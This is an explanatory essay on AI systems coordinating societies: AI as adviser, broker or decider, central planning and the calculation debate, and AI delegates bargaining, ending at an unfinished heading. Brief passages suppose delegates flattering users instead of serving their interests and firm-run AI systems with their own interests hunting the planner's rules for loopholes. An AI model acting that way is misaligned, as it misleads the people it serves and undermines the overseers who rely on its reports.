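# AI-coordinated decision-making for society and the evaluation of policies over decades

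## What would it mean for an AI system to coordinate a society?

AI-coordinated decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence to help a large group of people, up to a whole society, act together. An AI system might advise the group's government, arrange agreements among its members, or make decisions on their behalf. Economists, political theorists and AI researchers disagree about how much of this is possible and how much is wise. These questions are difficult partly because many of a society's decisions, such as those about pensions or energy, have most of their effects decades later, when the people who made them have left office.

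Suppose the UK government asks an AI system how to reform the state pension over the next fifty years. Under the current "triple lock", the pension rises each year by the highest of average earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal watchdog, sets out a baseline scenario in which state pension spending rises from 5 per cent of national output to about 9 per cent by 2075–76. If the pension rose only with earnings, spending would reach about 7 per cent. The government plans to raise the pension age to 68 in the late 2030s, and waiting until the mid-2040s would cost about £6 billion for each year of delay. The OBR presents these figures as illustrations of pressure on the budget and warns against reading them as forecasts.

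An AI system can write a plan from such figures in minutes, but coordinating a society also requires people to follow it. The plan works only if workers save more or retire later, employers keep older staff, and the next ten governments leave it alone, and each of them has some reason to leave the sacrifice to others. The plan is also hard to evaluate, because most of the people who adopt it will be dead before its results are in. Voters may not trust the system either, since they cannot retrace how it reached its answer and may well wonder who built it and what they wanted.

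### Coordination and how it fails

Coordination here means bringing many people's actions into a pattern that serves them better than acting separately. Sometimes announcing a rule is enough. Once drivers have a rule about which side of the road to use, for example, nobody gains by breaking it. Coordination is hard when each party would gain by breaking the rule.

For example, two fishing fleets might share one stock of fish. Each can keep to a safe limit or overfish. The table gives each fleet's average yearly profit in millions, using invented numbers.

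| | Fleet B keeps to the limit | Fleet B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fleet A keeps to the limit** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| **Fleet A overfishes** | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If B keeps to the limit, A earns 8 by overfishing and 6 by keeping to the limit. If B overfishes, A earns 3 by overfishing and 2 by keeping to the limit. So A does better by overfishing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both overfish and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by keeping to the limit. Game theorists call this type of coordination failure a prisoner's dilemma, and it happens here without either fleet making a mistake.

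The cause is an externality, which is a gain or loss to someone other than the person who chose the action. When A starts to overfish while B still holds back, A gains 2 and B loses 4, but A's own payoff includes only the gain of 2.

Promises alone don't change these payoffs, but a penalty does. If each fleet pays 3 whenever it overfishes, overfishing brings 5 instead of 6 when the other fleet holds back, and 0 instead of 2 when the other overfishes, so holding back is the better choice either way. But then somebody has to count the fish and collect the money. Fleets that meet every year can also punish each other by answering overfishing with overfishing, which deters it if both care enough about later years. Real fleets must also agree on how to divide the limit between them, which the table leaves out. Many divisions would leave every fleet better off than fishing without a limit, but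 each fleet prefers a different one.

North-east Atlantic mackerel has this problem. The UK, Norway, the EU, Iceland and the Faroe Islands all have a stake in the stock, and all receive the same yearly advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body. They have set their quotas separately, and catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent over fifteen years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, blames the excess for the stock's decline. In September 2025 ICES (2025) cut its advised catch by 70 per cent. The advised catch for 2026 is 174,357 tonnes, according to National Fisherman's *Atlantic mackerel quotas slashed as 2026 catch cuts issued*. Four of the parties then met without the EU.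 They noted the advice and settled on 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent more, according to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*.

### Three roles and three designs

All five parties to the mackerel dispute had the scientists' number, but they lacked a division of the catch that they would all accept and keep to. So it matters a good deal what job an AI system would have been given.

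As an **adviser**, the system would make recommendations, and it might estimate the safe catch and show each government what its quota would do to the stock. As a **broker**, it would search for a division of the catch and propose it to the five parties, who could accept or refuse. As a **decider**, it would set the quotas itself, and they would take effect without the parties' approval. Japan's government is trying out something close to an adviser, a system for about 180,000 officials that searches old parliamentary answers and will soon draft new ones. The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants* reports that policy judgements stay with staff.

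These roles are not sharply separated. If a minister signs every recommendation unread, the AI adviser is in effect making the decisions, although no one voted for that change. People can also consent to an AI's decisions before a dispute arises. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines contracts in which the signatories agree to take any disputes to an AI adjudicator. Its rulings would trigger payments automatically, and a human appeal would be available for a fee. The signatories would consent once, to the procedure, and could not veto a ruling.

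The system's role determines how much force its output has, while its design determines how it turns millions of people's wants and circumstances into a single pattern of action. There are three main candidate designs.

One way an AI system could coordinate a society is as a central planner, a single authority that decides what is produced and who gets it, in place of market prices. The system would have access to the whole economy's data. The classic objection is Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, the argument that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people and cannot all be gathered in one place.

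A second design gives each person an AI delegate that negotiates, votes or speaks for them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how this might work. The delegate reads the relevant documents and asks the person about anything unclear. It then trades offers with other delegates through a neutral system, which can receive private information without passing it on. The delegate returns with a proposal and explains what the person would have had to give up to get a better deal.

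The third design combines people's views through an AI mediator, which drafts statements or deals for a whole group to judge. In Forethought's version, the mediator privately interviews 3 to 300 people, identifies where they agree and disagree, drafts a proposal, and revises it in response to complaints until it has broad support.

Any design can fill any role, which gives nine pairings:

| | Adviser | Broker | Decider |
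|---|---|---|---|
| **Central planner** | Recommends a plan for the economy | Offers a plan that firms and ministries may join | Sets output and allocation |
| **Bargaining delegates** | Tell people what deal to hold out for | Find a deal that people then approve | Sign deals without asking |
| **Combining views** | Tells a minister what the public agrees on | Drafts a statement for the group to vote on | Turns the combined view into a rule |

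Some of these forms of coordination are more feasible than others. A planner that recommends a mackerel quota needs a decent model of the stock, while one that imposes the quota also needs fishing crews to comply. A delegate that misreads the person it represents can do little harm if it has to report back, because the person can refuse the deal, but that protection is lost if the delegate has the power to sign. A summary of public opinion can leave a disagreement unresolved, whereas a system that turns opinions into rules has to decide who loses.

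Feasibility also depends on the design. Forethought ranks its proposals roughly by how achievable they are, starting with group facilitation, which it considers fairly feasible with existing models. It considers automated negotiation ready for low-stakes experiments, such as setting the office thermostat. For high-stakes negotiation, it says that the necessary security does not exist and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve a person's real interests when flattery would please them more. Confidential monitoring comes last, which is a problem for cases like mackerel fishing, where each party would want proof that the others were keeping to their quotas.

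### Effects that take decades to appear

The pension plan is a long-horizon policy, one whose main effects appear ten or more years after its adoption. To judge any policy, people have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy. No one can observe a counterfactual, and this makes even a single year's policy hard to judge. In autumn 2026 ICES doubled its advised mackerel catch, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* links the change to a recovery of the spawning stock above its critical threshold. The stock recovered even though four governments had set a limit far above the earlier advice of 174,357 tonnes. Whether the extra quota did harm depends on how many fish would be in the sea if everyone had kept to that advice, which can only be estimated with a model.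 Models also change, and ICES attributed part of its 2025 cut to a revised picture of the stock after a review of its assessment.

For many short-term questions, a randomised trial provides a good substitute for the counterfactual. To learn whether a reminder letter makes workers save more for old age, researchers might send it to a randomly chosen half of 20,000 workers and compare the two groups' savings a year later. Because chance alone decided who got the letter, the groups are otherwise alike on average, so the savings of the group without a letter are a good estimate of what the other group would have saved without one.

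A national pension reform is hard to evaluate with this method. A country has one state pension, and everyone pays for it through the same taxes, so the reform leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Even if the government could assign people to the reform at random, it would have to wait until the 2070s for the full result.

The triple lock shows how far off expectations can be. The OBR estimates that by 2029–30 it will have added £15.5 billion a year to pension spending, compared with a pension that rose with earnings. Under the original assumptions, the figure would have been £5.2 billion. Inflation turned out more volatile, and earnings growth weaker, than in the two decades before the policy began. The effect on cost is relatively easy to estimate, because the counterfactual is just another formula applied to the same pensioners. It is far harder to estimate how the lock has changed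 when people retire or how much they save privately.

Waiting for better evidence also has consequences. The OBR finds that acting early on the public finances costs much less than acting late. Josephs and Miles (2026) describe the dilemma in *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*, the slides that accompanied the OBR's findings: "Huge uncertainty – but waiting would push risk onto future generations". That risk is an externality across time, and the designs above don't fully address it. A taxpayer of 2075 who is not yet born cannot brief a delegate or sit for an interview with a mediator, so somebody alive today has to decide how much that person's interests count.

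### Why the question is live in 2026

AI agents are systems that use software tools to work towards a given goal with little supervision. In 2026 they can read large collections of documents, question people, draft agreements and exchange offers with other agents, which covers much of the routine work in all three designs. Two organisations argue that people should soon make a deliberate effort to apply these abilities to society's decisions.

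*Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, begins with past failures such as institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades and wars that all sides came to regret. Advanced AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so societies would have to make choices in months that once took years. AI could also help them make those choices, through "epistemic" tools that check facts or forecast events and coordination tools that find deals and verify that the parties keep them. Because societies are often slow to build what they already know how to build, Qureshi expects that a few hundred capable people could get these tools built sooner, and that even a few months might matter if a way to verify safety agreements arrived before the dangerous systems did.

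Qureshi answers three objections. The first is that companies may build these tools anyway. Qureshi thinks they probably will where there is profit, but there is less money in forecasting for the public good or in tools for ethical reasoning. The second is that the work might speed up dangerous AI, since a system that forecasts well may also plan well. Qureshi replies that any such effect is tiny compared with that of the billions already going into AI, and that builders can choose safer projects such as fact-checkers. The third is that people could misuse the tools. Qureshi guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or from failing to find a deal that is better for everyone.

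Much of the argument depends on the reply about misuse, but the fishing example supports only half of that reply. The two fleets ruin their stock without malice, and a good broker would help them. But the same broker could help them fix the price of fish, which would benefit both fleets at the expense of everyone who eats it. Since coordination is always among particular people, making it easier could also leave a society with several well-organised factions at odds with one another.

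Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) compares humanity's present approach to AI to that of a space traveller who steps out onto an unknown planet without checking for air, and who would survive only by luck. In the "more sensible world" of the title, people would use AI to trace where claims come from, get good forecasts on demand, be warned before making decisions they would regret, and strike deals that are now unenforceable. Forethought grants that deep disagreements about values could persist in such a world and that its problems might still prove too hard. It worries in particular that coordination tools could be used for price-setting, crime rings and coup plots. It supports only versions that favour defence over attack, and says it has seen no convincing analysis of which versions those are.

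The two cases are less independent than they look, because 80,000 Hours acknowledges drawing extensively on an earlier Forethought article. They differ mainly in confidence, with 80,000 Hours calling the field immature and recommending it to fewer people than Forethought would. Both argue from what the tools could do, and neither cites a society whose large decisions have measurably improved because of them. Both also treat AI mostly as an adviser and broker. Neither proposes a central planner, a much older idea that economists debated long before there were computers to run it.

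## Could one AI system plan an economy?

The modern debate over central planning began with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), an essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises imagined a state that owns every factory, mine and machine and gives its citizens coupons for consumer goods. People could swap coupons, so beer and lemonade would acquire prices. But nobody would buy or sell blast furnaces or coal mines, so these would have no prices.

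Mises thought that planners without market prices could not tell a good plan from a bad one. Suppose they must choose between carrying grain to a city by railway, which takes a lot of steel to build, and by canal, which takes a lot of digging. Engineers can list the steel and labour that each project needs. To find out which is cheaper, the planners also have to know what else the steel and labour could have produced. In a market economy, the prices of steel and labour are a rough guide to this.

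In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error, and the economist Abba Lerner defended a similar scheme. As Friedman describes it in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, the board announces a price for every good, and state-owned firms must produce up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as the price. If the board prices shovels at £10, for example, firms might make 800 while households want 1,000. The board then tries £12, and if firms make 900 and households want 900, it keeps that price. It doesn't need to know how each firm operates, because empty or overflowing warehouses show whether to raise or lower each price. Lange also expected the board to plan long-term investment better than a market could, because short-lived swings of opinion would not sway it.

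Many economists believed at the time that Lange had won. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the American socialist Robert Heilbroner, who remembered that belief from his student days. In 1990, as the Soviet bloc was collapsing, Heilbroner conceded that Mises had been right.

### Four objections to a planner

Hayek had meanwhile shifted the argument from calculation to the knowledge problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that a planner with all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic, but argued that prices let people coordinate without anyone having all those facts. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine.

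Hayek and later critics of planning have made four different objections, which are easy to run together:

| Objection | Why the planner fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Computation** | It has the facts but cannot work out the plan in time | Millions of prices all affect one another |
| **Scattered facts** | The facts lie with millions of people and change daily | A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty tomorrow |
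| **Tacit knowledge** | People know things that they cannot fully put into words | A bank manager senses that a borrower is in trouble |
| **Discovery** | The knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something | Nobody knew how many people would want a Walkman until Sony sold it |

Early enthusiasts for computer planning focused on computation. The Soviet government set 22 million prices, according to the economist Yuri Maltsev, a fierce critic of socialism who wrote a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay. Maltsev also repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a fully balanced plan for the next year. Lange was more hopeful. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he replied to Hayek that an electronic computer could solve the equations "in less than a second".

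Two governments considered using computers to plan their economies. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to run the Soviet economy. The CIA was worried enough to create a task force, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, but the Soviet authorities balked at the cost, over $1 trillion in today's money, and never built the network. In 1971 Chile's socialist government began a more modest system, Cybersyn, which sent data by telex, but the 1973 coup ended it. Neither project got far enough to show whether a computer could plan an economy.

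### A model in which AI favours the centre

A planner with a fast computer still needs the knowledge to put into it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model mathematically how AI might change both the knowledge and the capacity to use it. The model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the branches of a café chain. Either headquarters owns every café or each manager owns one. Everyone then decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then split the profit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it would add to the groups that could form.

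Ownership affects effort by changing how the gains from that effort are split. A manager who owns a café could run it without headquarters, and so can bargain for a larger share of what extra effort brings in. A manager who owns nothing lacks that fallback and has less reason to make the effort. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can make them work together, for instance by sending spare staff from one to another.

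Two numbers describe this trade-off. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how much the value of a manager's extra effort is multiplied when headquarters directs the cafés jointly. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the effort's value that the manager could get alone. Suppose a week spent on a new menu adds £100 when one café works with headquarters. If λ is 1.5, it adds £150 when headquarters runs that café jointly with another. If α is 0.2, it adds £20 when the manager works alone. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more in total if λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which here is 1.6.

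Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge. Suppose a café is worthless without what its manager knows, and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on. Owning one café's ovens then adds nothing when headquarters deals with the other café's manager, so central ownership brings no gain and still weakens the managers' incentives. Local ownership is better in this case, however much the cafés could gain from working together. But if AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the earlier condition applies again.

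The last ingredient is the centre's processing capacity, K, which is the number of cafés, out of a total of N, that headquarters can take into account at once. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the Shapley value gives a weight of 9/22, or 0.409, to what a manager's effort adds in partnership with headquarters, and a weight of 0.5 to what it adds when the manager works alone. (It also counts what the effort adds when everyone works together, but that is the same under either kind of ownership.) A manager who owns a café therefore has an incentive of 0.409 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.509, or 5.09 across all ten. Under central ownership, a manager's incentive is 0.409 × λ if headquarters can process that café and zero if it can't.

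If headquarters can process five cafés, the managers' incentives add up to 2.045 × λ, which exceeds 5.09 only if λ is above about 2.49. If it can process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. So if joint direction made effort 50 per cent more productive (λ = 1.5), an AI system that doubled headquarters' capacity from five cafés to ten would make central ownership the better arrangement. Central ownership can also be better below the threshold, because the formula leaves out the extra effort that headquarters makes when it owns more.

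### From a café chain to an economy

Managers in the model cannot make deals without headquarters. That is reasonable for a café chain, but a market consists largely of such deals, and the users of tin in Hayek's example adjust to one another with no headquarters. The model therefore compares two ways to run an organisation that already has a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend its lesson to whole economies, but the model alone can't show that a planner would do better than a market. It also has only one headquarters, with no rivals, and nobody in it lies about what they know.

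Much of their evidence comes from American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a headquarters system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The four largest firms' share of the sector has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

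These cases show that a central system can replace much local judgement about what to bake or stock. But Walmart plans its stores inside a market. It can see what rivals charge, it buys from suppliers who have other customers, and it would lose business if it planned badly. A planner for the whole economy would have none of these checks. The trends also began long before modern AI and have other causes, such as private-equity firms buying and merging small businesses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the trends may not predict what happens as AI becomes more powerful.

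Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that could keep decisions local. AI may fail in rare situations for which it has little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions on board. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want a human judge or therapist. AI can also spread knowledge outwards. If it gave a café manager head office's expertise, local ownership might become practical where it wasn't before. They expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, although they allow that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods.

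### Which objections survive better AI?

The objection that planning an economy would take too much computing is now the weakest of the four. In *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI system that runs the economy, Parson (2020) points out that nobody has specified the planning problem exactly enough to say how much computing it would take. But the objection always depended on the computers available at the time, and even the critics of planning no longer rely on it much.

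Scattered facts are also less of an obstacle to planning than they were. Hayek argued that a planner would have to work from statistics, which lump together goods that differ in quality and location. A modern database can list each item separately, tills record sales as they happen, and sensors can detect idle machines. Parson thinks it is plausible, and perhaps likely, that the data needed to estimate market prices already exist, especially for production.

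Consumers' wants are harder to predict. Boettke and colleagues quote Spyridon Samothrakis, a supporter of computerised planning, who argues that most people share top priorities, such as food and shelter, and that their habits change slowly enough for machine learning to forecast demand. They reply that people want shelter in very different forms. One household would give up floor space for a garden, while another would take a small home without a garden and spend the money on something else. Forecasts based on past purchases are also least reliable when prices and products change a lot, which is when a planner would most need them.

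Better AI has weakened the objection about tacit knowledge but hasn't fully answered it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Cyclists, for example, can balance without being able to explain how. Cosmos Institute, which supports people who build AI, gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner about a loan and picks up on posture and the rhythm of speech without being able to list the cues. The objection would be decisive if a planner could use only what people put into words, but machine learning works from examples and doesn't need an explanation. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that there are now good self-driving cars, although Polanyi thought that no schooling in theory could replace a driver's skill.

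Cosmos Institute also replies that the bank manager interprets people, which it considers a different kind of task from steering a car. It adds that somebody has to choose what to record, so a system trained on transcripts and loan outcomes will learn nothing from a handshake that nobody filmed. This is a real limit of particular datasets, but it shrinks as people record more. Neither reply shows that a machine could never do the bank manager's job.

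The discovery objection holds up best. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that better computing cannot replace the process by which competition produces new knowledge. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 against the objections of the rest of the company, whose surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed. A planner with a complete record of what consumers said they wanted in 1978 would have had no reason to make it.

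An AI planner could still have ideas like Morita's and test them, perhaps by giving a new device to a few thousand people and watching what they did with it. But one system would decide which ideas got tested. In a market, someone who thinks everybody else is wrong can raise money and try anyway, and if the idea fails, the loss falls mainly on the people who backed it. To keep that variety of ideas, a planner would have to keep funding projects that it predicted would fail.

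Boettke and colleagues also argue that if the planner and the firms all have the same AI, the firms together will always use more knowledge, because there are more of them and each is close to its own problems. That may be true, but ten café managers can together know more than headquarters and still all run short of milk on the same day. λ measures the gain from avoiding such failures, and none of these economists has estimated it for a whole economy.

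In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood argue, against Boettke and Candela, that advances in computing are relevant to whether socialist planning is feasible. They seem to be right about the first three objections, but that doesn't mean planning would work, because discovery and honesty remain problems.

### Misreporting and rival AI systems

Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors a month, and its manager earns a bonus for beating a target. If the manager tells the planner that the limit is 80, the target will be easy to beat. Hayek raised this kind of problem against Lange's scheme, which would have needed many controllers to check that managers were keeping costs down. Soviet planners sometimes made the problem worse. Maltsev describes a rule that set an enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so it earned more profit by spending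 more.

Parson's thought experiment isolates the problem by giving an imaginary planner, Max, unlimited computing power. In one version, Quantity Max tells every firm what inputs it will get and what it must produce, and all the quantities match. Human managers could still cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat workers if they could hide it. Parson rejects Quantity Max for this reason and concludes that faster computers would not solve the problem.

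Better monitoring would help with part of the problem of getting accurate information from factories. A camera can count the tractors that leave a factory, but it can't show how many the factory would have made if everyone had tried harder. The planner could estimate that figure from similar factories, unless their managers were also keeping output below capacity. Supporters of planning acknowledge this problem. In *Problem with Technosocialism*, an extract from their article, Boettke and Candela quote Cockshott and Cottrell, two advocates of computerised planning, who say that it must be in people's interest to supply accurate information.

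The factory may also have its own AI system. Parson considers firms run by AI systems that are separate from Max and have their own interests, and expects them to bargain with Max on more equal terms than human managers could. Such a system could search the planner's rules for loopholes far more thoroughly than a person would. It would also make the economy harder to predict, because the firm's actions would depend on its forecast of the plan, while the plan would depend on a forecast of those actions.

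The café model can show what happens when the economy grows along with the planner. Suppose AI doubles the number of cafés that headquarters can process, from five to ten, but also makes cafés so easy to run that there are now twenty. With N = 20, K = 10 and α still at 0.2, the threshold for λ is 2.44, almost the same as the original 2.49. More capacity favours the centre only if it grows faster than the number of things to coordinate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a similar possibility, in which machines create more contingencies for other machines to consider.

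A planner could avoid some of these difficulties by using copies of itself to run every firm. If the copies shared its aims, they would have no reason to lie to it. But workers and customers would still have private information, and nobody outside the planner could try an idea it had rejected.

Leaving AI to the market does not guarantee that decisions stay dispersed, either. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu agrees with Hayek that decentralisation is valuable but notes that the companies leading AI development are in the business of centralising information. He concludes that keeping an economy decentralised may now take more regulation, though Hayek's followers have usually wanted less.

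### What would the planner maximise?

A planner with excellent information can still have terrible aims. Acemoglu points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information to allocate the grain properly but used it to extract as much grain as possible.

Even a well-meaning planner needs a goal that somebody has written down, whereas a market needs no stated overall goal. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) starts from the premise that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective while people have many different ones, so any choice of objective creates winners and losers.

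Parson prefers a design with as narrow a goal as possible, called Pigovian Max after a type of tax that charges people for the harm they do to others. Buyers and sellers would agree on a price as they do now, and Max would then add a tax or subsidy to reflect the effects on everyone else. In the earlier fishing example, if fleet A overfished while fleet B held back, Max would charge A 4, the amount B would lose. Since A would gain only 2, it would stop. Parson also considers Price Max, which would set every price in the economy and let firms choose what to make, but it would have to collect or imitate all the information that markets already produce.

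This is a much weaker kind of planning than the kind Mises attacked. It relies on the market for most of its information, and Parson admits that its reasoning partly repeats Hayek's. The design also has to account for misreporting, because traders who know that an adjustment is coming may rig the price they first agree on.

Pigovian Max must still decide how much each harm matters. If it is also to take account of who gains and who loses, it needs an explicit definition of social welfare. Parson suggests that four numbers could come close to specifying one:

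- how much extra weight to give to people who are worse off
- how much less to count effects that come later (the discount rate)
- how strongly to avoid risk
- how to weigh material consumption against other things that matter, such as the environment

Small changes in these numbers can have large effects. A benefit of £100 in fifty years counts as about £61 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, but about £14 at 4 per cent. A planner might therefore approve a pension or energy policy at one rate and reject it at the other, even with the same forecast of its effects.

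Parson would leave the four numbers to a democratic process, such as a vote in the legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens. Parson sees capture as the greatest danger. Anyone who could shift Max's goal even slightly in their own favour would gain enormous power, and the public might not notice, because the system would look neutral. Four broad numbers leave little room to favour a particular company, but someone could interfere at any of the many technical steps between those numbers and the tax on a litre of petrol.

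Max also has to learn what is good for each person. Economists often assume that people's purchases show this, but they are an unreliable guide because people also buy cigarettes and fail to save for retirement. Max could raise the price of a third drink to discourage it, which some drinkers would welcome and others would resent. Parson worries about paternalism and proposes a personal AI assistant, Mini-Max, which would learn what its user wants on reflection and pass on only what the central system needs. Mini-Max closely resembles the AI delegate. If delegates learned their users' wishes that well, they might be able to make deals directly with one another. Researchers have begun to test this arrangement alongside a planner.

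## Could AI agents coordinate people by bargaining for them?

If AI delegates understood their users well enough, they could bargain directly with one another, and no planner would have to put a price on each harm. The economic case for this goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy the crops.

Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher £300 a year and destroy crops worth £400. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher won't buy the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer can pay the rancher £350 not to buy it, which leaves each of them £50 better off. If the damage were £200, the rancher would buy the steer under either law. So when bargaining is free, the law determines who pays, but the herd is the same size.

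Bargaining usually has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating an agreement and enforcing it. If a lawyer charges £150 to draw up the contract, the fee is more than the £100 the farmer and the rancher would gain together. The rancher then buys the steer, and £100 goes to waste. These costs grow with the number of people involved. A factory might do £5 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, but nobody will visit 10,000 homes to negotiate over £5 each, so governments usually set a general rule.

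### From a preference to a payment

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI delegates could make such negotiations almost free. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a user lives with a child who has asthma, so the user's delegate posts a high price for diesel vehicles to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then either pays the residents or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the delegates drop their prices at once.

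Krier's harder case is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. Each homeowner's delegate works out the smallest payment its user would accept. The delegates then join a "bargaining club" and enter these minimums privately. Software turns the minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for every homeowner.

Suppose four homeowners would accept minimum payments of £10,000, £15,000, £20,000 and £25,000, and the project is worth £120,000 to the developer. Paying each of them £25,000 satisfies everyone and costs £100,000, so the developer builds. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because too high a claim prevents the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. This mostly holds for the first three homeowners, but the fourth one's minimum sets the price. If the fourth homeowner claimed £29,000, the total would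 be £116,000, the developer would still build, and all four would get £29,000. Since no homeowner knows the others' minimums, each has some reason to exaggerate.

The club could remove that temptation by having the developer name a price first and letting the project go ahead only if that price meets every homeowner's minimum. But the developer would then have a reason to offer too little. At £24,000 each, the fourth homeowner would refuse, and a project that could have benefited everyone would fail.

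Krier proposes two remedies for people who hold out for absurd prices. One is a recurring fee, set as a percentage of the price they claim. At 1 per cent a year, a claim of £25,000 would cost £250 and one of £1 million would cost £10,000. The other makes any group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose out because it was blocked, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. The delegates of those who lost out would add up the losses and collect the money.

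Both remedies have drawbacks. Homeowners who sincerely can't bear to lose the view also have to pay the fee, and tenants would have their own reason to exaggerate. Krier says the clubs can be voluntary, but people who plan to hold out have no reason to join a club that charges them for it. If the remedies are compulsory, homeowners lose the right to refuse without paying, and some authority has to make them pay.

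### Why some good deals still fail

The developer's problem is an instance of a general result from *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983). When a buyer and a seller each know their own value for an item but not the other's, and the ranges of possible values overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

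For example, a student wants to hold a noisy party, and the neighbour has the right to refuse. The party's value to the student and the noise's cost to the neighbour are each equally likely to be any amount from £0 to £100. The student writes down an offer, and the neighbour writes down a demand. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the party goes ahead and the student pays the neighbour the average of the two.

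The neighbour has a reason to ask for more than the noise costs them, and the student has a reason to offer less than the party is worth. If each responds as well as possible to the other, the neighbour asks for two-thirds of the true cost plus £25, and the student offers two-thirds of the true value plus £8.33. When the cost is £30 and the value is £70, the neighbour asks for £45, the student offers £55, and they settle on £50. When the cost is £40 and the value is £60, the neighbour asks for £51.67 and the student offers only £48.33, so the party doesn't happen, even though it would have produced a gain of £20.

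With these strategies, the party happens only if its value exceeds its cost by at least £25, or 1/4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure does better on average in this case. To see how much it loses, let *g* be the gap between value and cost. Larger gaps are rarer, and the probability density of a gap of size *g* is 1 − *g*. The average gain if every worthwhile party went ahead is therefore

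∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives 9/64, which is about 84 per cent of 1/6. Only 56 per cent of worthwhile parties take place, but the ones that don't would have produced the smallest gains.

The textbook section *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why the loss is unavoidable. To make both the student and the neighbour report honestly in every case, a procedure would have to give each of them the whole gain from the deal, because anyone who gets less can profit by misreporting. That would take 1/3 on average, but the deals produce only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

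This result covers every possible set of bargaining rules, so AI delegates can't escape it by negotiating faster or more cleverly. A mediator could do better if it could observe how much the party was worth to the student without asking. But Krier wants delegates to keep people's underlying data private, which preserves the incentive to exaggerate. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes gain by misleading a mediator, and hopes to make those occasions rare or hard to recognise.

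Adding more people can make bargaining easier or harder. In a market with many buyers and sellers of the same thing, the average loss per person shrinks towards zero, because anyone who asks too much loses the sale to someone else. Trucks that can choose among many streets are in roughly this position, but the developer needs every homeowner to agree to the same building. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when everyone must agree and values are private and independent, the probability of approving a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. In a large group, one person's exaggeration is unlikely to block the deal, so everyone is tempted to exaggerate. The problem may be less severe if neighbours' values are correlated, since one person's report is then evidence about another's value. Otherwise the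 group has to give up unanimity, and some people will be bound by a deal they refused.

### How well do AI agents bargain?

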